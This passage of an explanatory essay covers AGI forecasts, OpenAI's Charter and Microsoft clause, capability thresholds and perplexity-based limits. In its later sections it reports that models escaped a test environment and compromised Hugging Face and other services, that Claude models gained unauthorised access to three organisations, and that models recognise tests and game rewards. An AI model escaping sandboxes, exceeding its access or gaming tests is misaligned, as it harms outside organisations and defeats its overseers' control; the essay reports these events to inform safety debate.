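- score at least 90 per cent on a set of puzzles that need common sense to work out what a word such as "it" refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
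- learn to explore all 24 rooms in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with less than 100 hours of play

"Unified" meant that the system had to be able to explain its answers and describe its progress in the game, so a bundle of separate narrow programs would not count. The question's text admitted that AGI was hard to define and that these criteria arguably set a lower bar than another Metaculus question about machines matching people. The site later changed the title to *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020)

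Metaculus posted a harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), on 23 August 2020. Its version of the Turing test lasts two hours, and judges are told to ask difficult questions and can send images and audio, according to a copy of the question on Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts. The system must also do well in every subject of a broad knowledge test, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from written instructions.

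The weaker question requires no physical work, while the model car makes physical ability part of the harder one. Forecasters on the same site have consistently put the second event years after the first:

| Date of forecast | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2051 | About 2070 |
| January 2022 | – | 2055 |
| June 2025 | – | 2033 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
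| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The 2070 figure comes from Sarma and colleagues, the next two from *Futures with Digital Minds*, and the February 2026 figure from Longterm Wiki. The 2051 figure is an estimate from The Decoder, which reported that the median for weakly general AI had once moved about 25 years earlier, to January 2026.

There was no winner by the end of January 2026, and the forecast had already moved to 2027 by then. The median forecast for general AI also shifted. It reached April 2030 sometime before October 2025, moved later, to 2033, and then returned to 2030. Overall, forecasters now expect much earlier dates, but they have sometimes moved their forecasts too far.

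Both questions were still open in mid-2026, when Metaculus put the middle half of forecasts for weakly general AI between September 2026 and November 2029, and for general AI between March 2028 and October 2036. Models were already solving research problems in mathematics, but none had met all the criteria for weakly general AI. In a February 2026 post relayed by Blockchain News, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick noted that leading models had met several of them. The criterion based on the game Montezuma's Revenge, on which MuZero scored zero in 2019, was still unmet. The limit on SAT exams in the training data may also be hard to meet, whatever a model's ability, because developers who train on much of the web can hardly keep the number of exams below ten.

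Exact criteria make it possible to settle a forecast, but people who want to know when AGI will arrive may end up predicting when a system will pass tests involving a video game and a model car. On Manifold, the question *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76 per cent, so traders thought the first system to meet the criteria probably would not deserve the name AGI. Very little money was at stake, so this is only weak evidence. The Metaculus questions also still depend on human judgement. A credible statement from the developers can settle the weaker question, and if people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it.

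### Which forecasts have come due

Some of the 2016 survey's narrow predictions can already be checked. Researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. Language models could do both by those dates, and could write the essays some years early. The predictions for driving a truck (2027), working in retail (2031) and working as a surgeon (2053) can be checked when those dates arrive.

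Respondents to the 2023 survey were much too cautious about mathematics. They gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. Faisal reports that Alpöge proved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November 2026. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how likely AI was to solve one of these problems by 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less.

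The same panel underestimated progress in programming. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent at the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed.

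Experts may have underestimated how soon AI would be good at their own kind of work. In 2016, researchers expected machines to replace surgeons within about 30 to 45 years, but to need 80 to 120 years to replace AI researchers. In 2023, respondents naming a job that would be among the last replaced chose "computer and mathematical" jobs more often than any other category. AI has since improved faster at mathematics and programming than at almost anything else.

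The 2019 forecasts for AGI itself are much harder to judge. "Decades or even centuries" is wrong by Altman's 2019 definition, which the models of 2026 meet, but could still prove right by the New York Times definition. The bet by half of OpenAI's staff comes due around 2035, but people could disagree about whether it came true unless they first agree on what share of valuable work is "most" and whether physical work counts. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 and Brooks's of 2200 have the same problem.

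Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents gave percentages, but there is no agreed list of all paid tasks to check them against. Their prediction of 40 per cent by 2023 is therefore more precise than most but not much easier to test. To test the public's forecast of a 54 per cent chance by 2028, somebody would also have to decide what counts as "almost all" tasks. Even a clear outcome would not prove that forecast right or wrong, since a 54 per cent chance allows for either.

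Etzioni did not predict a date. He made a claim about progress up to 2019, and it looks wrong now. GPT-2 already existed, and the general models of 2026 grew out of its approach. If those models are closer to AGI than the programs of 2009 were, the field had moved forward by the time he spoke. He might have replied that nobody could have known this in July 2019, which is a fair defence of his judgement but doesn't make the statement correct.

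### What a rough forecast can still do

Forecasts of AGI can still be useful despite these problems. A vague target distorts comparisons between different sources much more than comparisons between rounds of the same survey, because any peculiarity of the wording affects every round. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation 48 years earlier. In 2023, the framing of the question alone changed the HLMI date by 17 years, more than the change between surveys. But Grace and her colleagues point out that even the framing with the later date gave an earlier one than the previous year's combined forecast. Respondents had clearly changed their minds, whatever they meant by HLMI.

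Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts moved in the same direction across surveys, prediction sites and models based on computing power, and across several definitions. This agreement is reassuring but is weaker evidence than it seems, because forecasters read the same news and one another's forecasts. Repeated surveys can also be slow to reflect change. The forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-2 and its much more capable successor, GPT-3, were released in that time.

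Definitions don't explain all the disagreement. In the 2016 survey, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74, although both groups read the same definition. The optimists also haven't clearly been better at short-term forecasting. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on 2025 progress as people who expected it later.

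For some decisions, a rough date is enough. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts to defence planners' scenarios. Planners may disagree about how likely an attack is, but they prepare for it if it is plausible and would matter a great deal. A government that thinks AGI could arrive in five to thirty years has reason to train inspectors now, whether the median forecast is 2033 or 2047.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an ability first exists, when widely sold products use it, and when it measurably affects the economy. US factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to show its full effect on productivity. Software can spread faster, but one person could still predict AGI by 2030 and another no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both could be right. Security officials care most about when an ability first exists, because a dangerous ability matters before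 it is on sale, while people who plan schools and job training can watch for the later effects. In war games that RAND ran in 2024, participants' advice changed greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

A vague definition also makes it easy for forecasters to avoid being proved wrong. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of a small set of past predictions, which found that forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the prediction. The 15-year forecast by OpenAI's staff in 2019 and the 24-year forecast in the 2023 HLMI survey both fit this pattern. Forecasters who must say in advance what would count as AGI can't keep moving the date without admitting a mistake.

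*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) forecasts a narrower event, the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that could take over the programming at an AI company. One of its methods uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programming. The forecasters estimate how long (uplift − 1) takes to double, then extend the trend to the level they expect of an automated coder. For example, suppose AI now makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and an automated coder would make them 5 times as fast. Then (uplift − 1) has to grow from 0.5 to 4, which is three doublings, and if each takes six months the forecast is a year and a half. The forecasters could be wrong about the trend or the level required, but companies can measure uplift in the meantime and correct the forecast.

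## What the loose definition did to contracts and safety plans

A wrong forecast about AGI makes the forecaster somewhat less credible. A promise or contract that depends on AGI is more serious, because somebody has to judge from evidence that its condition has been met, and do so early enough for the judgment to be useful. OpenAI made such a promise and signed such a contract before anyone had a test for AGI.

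### A promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise fits the company's mission, which OpenAI would also consider fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI.

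The trigger is a forecast, which makes sense because help would be of little use once the other project has finished. But the forecast depends on the definition of AGI, so the same rival might be two years from AGI under one reading of the Charter and twenty years from it under another. OpenAI alone would make the decision, and it would have to estimate the rival's chances without seeing its unreleased models and judge whether the rival was careful enough to deserve help.

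The number causes trouble too. Suppose *n* projects are equally advanced, and the chance that any of them builds AGI within two years is *q*. Each project's chance of getting there first is then

*q ÷ n*

Even if AGI is certain to arrive, so that *q* = 1, two equal leaders have a chance of exactly 50 per cent each and three have about 33 per cent, so nobody's chance is better than even. The trigger would work if one project were far ahead, but it would fail in a close race, which is what OpenAI was worried about. If "success" means building AGI at all, even if not first, several projects could pass 50 per cent at once, and OpenAI would have to choose which to help.

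OpenAI could fairly reply that it wrote "typical" and "might", so it was free to act on other signs. That freedom makes the promise more sensible but also easier to ignore.

Under the Charter, OpenAI would leave a dangerous race, but the company has since proposed that everybody keep competing under the same limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that AI developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while they agree on common safety standards. They want many companies to succeed rather than one.

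### The clause in the Microsoft contract

Microsoft had money at stake in its agreement with OpenAI, so the companies could not leave the question of what counted as AGI entirely to OpenAI's judgement. In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. The term "pre-AGI" implied that the licence excluded AGI, but OpenAI published no test for AGI and did not say who would apply one.

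For many years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The clause was presumably meant to protect OpenAI's mission, since it would be hard to make AGI benefit all of humanity if one investor controlled its sale. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), follows the wording from 2019 onwards. It also quotes a 2023 joke by the columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, sends its early investors a cheque for their capped return and says "bye". The investors can do nothing because they agreed to those terms.

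#### A test in dollars

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement contained a more concrete test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion.

This test has almost nothing in common with the definitions OpenAI gave the public, because it doesn't compare the system with people or require it to learn or work autonomously. A company that makes a profit of $10 a month on each of a billion subscribers would earn $100 billion in ten months, even if its product were only a very good map. The reported wording also has no time limit, so a product that earned $2 billion a year for fifty years might count. A system that outperformed people at every kind of work could fail the test if competitors had similar systems and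 drove the price down to the cost of running them.

The test makes more sense as a financial term. Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI was able to pay its early investors everything it owed them, and the contract called that point "AGI". An accountant could come closer to checking it than a computer scientist could, although judging the "ability" to make a profit is still partly a matter of prediction.

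#### A panel, and then a calendar

Microsoft (2025) announced new terms in October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft did not say who would choose the experts or what standard they would use. In February 2026 the two companies stated jointly that the contract's definition of AGI had not changed, so the contract did contain one, but they did not disclose its wording.

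Verified AGI would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, so OpenAI stood to gain from declaring it early and Microsoft from a delay. Both companies therefore had reasons to want a panel to verify the claim. The panel could block a premature declaration, but it couldn't do anything about an overdue one, because only OpenAI could start the process.

The October terms also made a declaration of AGI matter less. Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models that came after AGI. It became free to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, its models would be subject to measurable limits on computing power, set far above what the leading models of the time needed.

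Six months later, on 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced another revision. The table compares the two versions. In it, "API" means the service that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive until AGI; continues through 2032 | Not exclusive; continues through 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
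| Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap on the total |
| OpenAI's sales through other cloud companies | API only on Microsoft's Azure until AGI | Any product on any cloud |

OpenAI's announcement in April does not mention AGI. Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in effect because the revenue payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the clause is gone. This is almost certainly right for the revenue payments and the licence to models and products, which now run to fixed dates. It is less certain for the research methods, because the old condition could still apply to them.

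The clause had been valuable to OpenAI even though nobody could say exactly when it would take effect. The technology columnist M.G. Siegler thinks it gave OpenAI power over Microsoft, because OpenAI could take back its technology if it achieved AGI. In his view, OpenAI gave up that power in exchange for permission to sell its models through Amazon's cloud. The timing fits, since Amazon's chief executive welcomed the news the same morning, a day before an Amazon cloud event.

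Fixed dates also spared the companies an argument over whether AGI had arrived. Under the October terms, lawyers would have had to ask whether Brockman's talk of an "AGI era" in September 2026 counted as a declaration of AGI, and the panel might have had to rule on a model that meets some definitions of AGI and fails others.

### Plans for a system nobody could describe

Dates are of little use in safety plans, because nobody knows in which year a system will become dangerous. In March 2019 Brockman and Sutskever said they were concerned that an AGI might pursue goals its operator had specified badly, that malicious people might take over an AGI already in use, and that an out-of-control economy might grow without improving human lives.

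They wanted to deal with these risks before AGI existed because powerful systems are hard to change once people are using them, and they gave the difficulty of adding security to the internet as an example. But in the same post they compared predicting the effects of AGI to predicting the effects of computers in 1900 or of the internet in 1950. An engineer in 1950 could have agreed that a worldwide computer network would need security without foreseeing how thieves would steal and use passwords.

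The three risks also require different work. Researchers can study how to give a machine the right goals and how to switch it off. Protecting against a takeover is closer to ordinary computer security, and distributing the economic gains is a matter for governments. Brockman and Sutskever's list was enough to start all three kinds of work, but it didn't specify which precaution had to be ready by when.

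#### One agent, many services or a gradual rise

The right precautions depend on the form general ability takes. If it comes as a single agent, like the system Fortune imagined choosing a factory site, there is one machine to test, and testing matters most just before its release. Its makers could keep it off the internet until they were satisfied with its goals. Governments would want to know who owned it. The Charter's promise fits this case best because it assumes that one project is close to finishing one system.

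If general ability comes as many services that work together, as Drexler proposed, each service could pass its own safety test while the whole collection does harm. For example, someone with bad intentions could connect a program that looks for weaknesses in software, one that writes code and one that sends messages, all of them ordinary products. Inspectors would need to watch the connections between services and, above all, any service that develops new services.

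If AGI develops gradually, a safety plan that starts when AGI arrives may never start, because there is no clear date of arrival. The developer needs a series of precautions, each tied to some ability short of AGI, and has to repeat its tests for every new model.

Events up to 2026 look most like the gradual case. Models became very good at programming and attacking software while still unable to do most physical work. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists several incidents in which models got out of control during tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had also accessed four other public services. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained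 unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A safety plan that took effect only at AGI would not have covered these models unless somebody had first declared them AGI.

### Capability thresholds

Developers responded by focusing on particular dangerous abilities instead of AGI. A capability threshold is a specific, testable ability that triggers a safety measure when a model reaches it. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, calls promises to act at such thresholds "if-then commitments". It notes that 16 AI companies signed frontier safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and that the approach suits people with very different beliefs about AI progress. Someone who expects dangerous models in 2027 and someone who expects them in 2060 can sign the same commitment, because it requires no safety measure until a model reaches the threshold.

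Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, describes how companies test for one such ability, which is helping people with basic technical training to create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For a biological weapon, the process could go like this:

1. The developer writes down the threshold in advance, because it considers the risk intolerable without sufficient safeguards.
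2. It recruits novices and asks them to carry out a simulation of a core sequence of steps in an attack.
3. Some of the novices can use the model and others can't, and the developer compares how often each group succeeds.
4. If the model helps too much, the developer has to put stronger safeguards in place.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each group has 20 people, and that 2 succeed without the model and 7 with it. Then

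*uplift = 7/20 − 2/20 = 35% − 10% = 25 percentage points*

With such small groups, chance alone could account for much of the difference. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

*1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 20 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.25*

The true uplift could therefore be from about zero to 50 points. The developer still has to decide how much uplift is intolerable and which end of that range to act on.

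This test is still much better than the Charter's trigger, because the developer can run it on a model it already has, and people who disagree about what AGI means can agree on how many novices succeeded. If the company tests early enough, it also gets the result before any harm occurs. A model could cross this threshold without being generally capable.

#### Where thresholds fail

Tests become less useful as models approach the maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI tracks scores on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering many subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4 per cent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93 per cent is impossible without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

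*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that a company that wants to release a model usually argues that the risk is below some upper bound. If the model fails at an easier version of a dangerous task, it probably can't do the real one. But if it passes, the company learns only that the model is at least that good. Once a model passes every available test, the tests no longer show an upper limit on its ability. Developers could turn to unsolved problems, such as open questions in mathematics, but these measure brilliance better than danger. Open Philanthropy judged that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role that companies and governments expected them to play.

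The developer also writes the threshold, runs the test and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, which makes its claims hard for outsiders to check. On 30 November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, which means getting models to behave as intended. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or will see the training start, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The article accepts that the company moved something, because its share prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month, and false statements there carry legal risk. Altman and Brockman described a similar pause at OpenAI in September, and outsiders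 have equally little evidence about it.

Another weakness is that developers can write a threshold only for an ability somebody has thought of, and this is harder to fix with better tests or inspectors.

### A limit based on prediction

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way round this on 22 November 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* he argued that companies should track perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p₁* to *p_N* are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next, then

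*loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N*

*perplexity = e^loss*

Pachocki reports the loss, which he calls log-perplexity. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 90, 50 and 10 per cent, the loss would be (0.105 + 0.693 + 2.303) ÷ 3, or about 1.03, and the perplexity about 2.8. On average, the model would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's figures come from internal code that it keeps out of training. The last two columns below are calculated from its losses, assuming natural logarithms.

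| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, able to converse fluently | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4, able to reason usefully step by step | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A later model with major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Next range in which Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The improvements in loss look small, but Pachocki believes that surprising abilities come mainly from them. Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and he does not know what will appear in the next range. He proposed that developers agree on a loss that none of them will go below until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He thought this was urgent because AI could conceivably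 produce an avalanche of improvements in training methods as soon as 2027, and he did not expect safety research to keep up.

Altman and Brockman took up the proposal on 30 November. They want limits on how smart a superintelligence may become relative to people, and these limits can change as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first condition is the ability to monitor models. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Neither of these limits refers to AGI, although their company's mission depends on the word.

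Altman and Brockman want to limit AI "relative to people", but a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code doesn't compare a model with a person. Somebody would have to work out separately how far above human ability a given loss puts a model, which brings back the problem of choosing the tasks and the people for the comparison.

The proposal also leaves the decision open. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that Pachocki did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he also set no first limit or date. Altman and Brockman accepted that interpreting any standard would involve some judgement, but did not say whose.

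#### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve. He shares Pachocki's main worry, that AI might improve itself without human oversight, but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

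Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and write code, which can make it much more capable without changing the loss. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The index in the last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of ability.

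| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss was about the same for GPT-4 and for GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Loss alone would have suggested that progress had stopped.

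Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure once something depends on it. If they can't improve pretraining, they may rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better, its models did better the more pretraining they had. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. A limit on pretraining might therefore make models behave worse. Kaplan warns that models have become better at recognising tests, which complicates the comparison.

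He would prefer a mixture of measures. Developers would benchmark finished models, test directly whether a model can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, and developers would wait for a time before using a new model to build its successor. The auditors matter most for anyone who doubts a company's account of its own pauses, because loss and other measurements don't help much if only the company can see them.

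Pachocki had already admitted some of these problems. He wrote that perplexity leaves out step-by-step reasoning, is hard to compare between companies because they use different data, and does not correspond to any task people care about. He also noted that no model can predict text perfectly and that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. This makes it hard to judge how large an improvement is. If a model improves from 0.76 to 0.69 and the floor is 0.60, it has removed 0.07 of the remaining 0.16, or 44 per cent. If the floor is 0.30, it has removed 0.07 of 0.46, or 15 per cent.

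So the two men disagree less than the headlines suggest, because Pachocki always meant perplexity to work alongside "other measurements". Benchmarks like those in Kaplan's index detect gains from reinforcement learning, but they become less informative over time and only cover abilities people have thought to test. Loss has neither fault. A limit that applied when a model crossed either threshold, such as a loss of 0.89 or an index of 145, would have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3.

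Both measures also have an advantage over limits on computing power, which companies can get around by using that power more efficiently. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some far fewer, so a limit at that level would not have covered most of them.

### Writing the target into law

A company can change a voluntary limit it has misjudged, but lawmakers need a definition that prosecutors and judges can apply to people who disagree with it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to provide one in September 2026, in a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to regulate it.

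Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the target as a system with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covers systems that somebody could easily modify to have such abilities, and any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including the overthrow of the US government. MeriTalk reports this wording in its account of the bill's introduction on 3 September. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the two lawmakers used a narrower definition when they presented the bill to the press on 23 September, under which the AI had to *exceed* human performance across "most domains".

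A prosecutor could reasonably argue that the strongest models of December 2026 already match people across a broad range of tasks. If so, the first wording covers products on sale now. Whether the second wording covers them is unsettled, because somebody would have to count the domains and decide how many are "most". Neither version specifies whether "human" means an average person or an expert. The word "cognitive" does remove the Charter's ambiguity about whether work such as plumbing and nursing counts.

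The part about disempowering humanity works more like a capability threshold, since it specifies a danger, however broad or narrow the system's abilities are. That threshold would be very hard to test, because nobody can let a model try to disempower humanity. Evidence would have to come from lesser abilities that the new department would monitor, such as evading a shutdown command.

The bill does answer the question of who decides better than the companies do. A public agency would review models, with advice from a board of independent experts, and development of advanced AI would stop until the agency had written its rules. But a company could be forced to close and a person could face up to 20 years in prison, so engineers would need to know in advance whether their work would break the law.

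Congress has not passed the bill, and Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described its chances as slim from the start. The day before the press launch, President Trump announced that government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. Taken literally, the new term would cover even a spam filter. A statute can avoid this confusion by defining its own terms, which is another reason for the bill's definition to be exact.

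### Why a loose term was still useful

Brockman and Sutskever had a good reason not to wait for a better definition in 2019. If safety is hard to add to a system that people already use, the work has to start while the system is still only vaguely defined. GPT-2 could barely translate a sentence at the time, so a company that wanted to set a threshold for help with biological weapons would have had nothing to test. "AGI" gave researchers and officials a name for future machines that they could worry about together, although they would have described those machines differently.

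An exact definition might also have been the wrong one. If OpenAI had tied its safety plans to criteria like those Metaculus chose for "weakly general" AI, which no system had fully met by the middle of 2026, the plans would not yet have taken effect when its models broke into Hugging Face.

A loose definition of AGI is much easier to defend in safety research than in the Charter's promise or the Microsoft clause. Researchers can study how to make machines follow the right goals without knowing which machine will be the first AGI. A company that has to give up a licence or abandon a race does need to know, yet OpenAI left the word undefined in both commitments. Microsoft was able to renegotiate its clause, but the Charter's promise has no other party who could ask for clearer terms.
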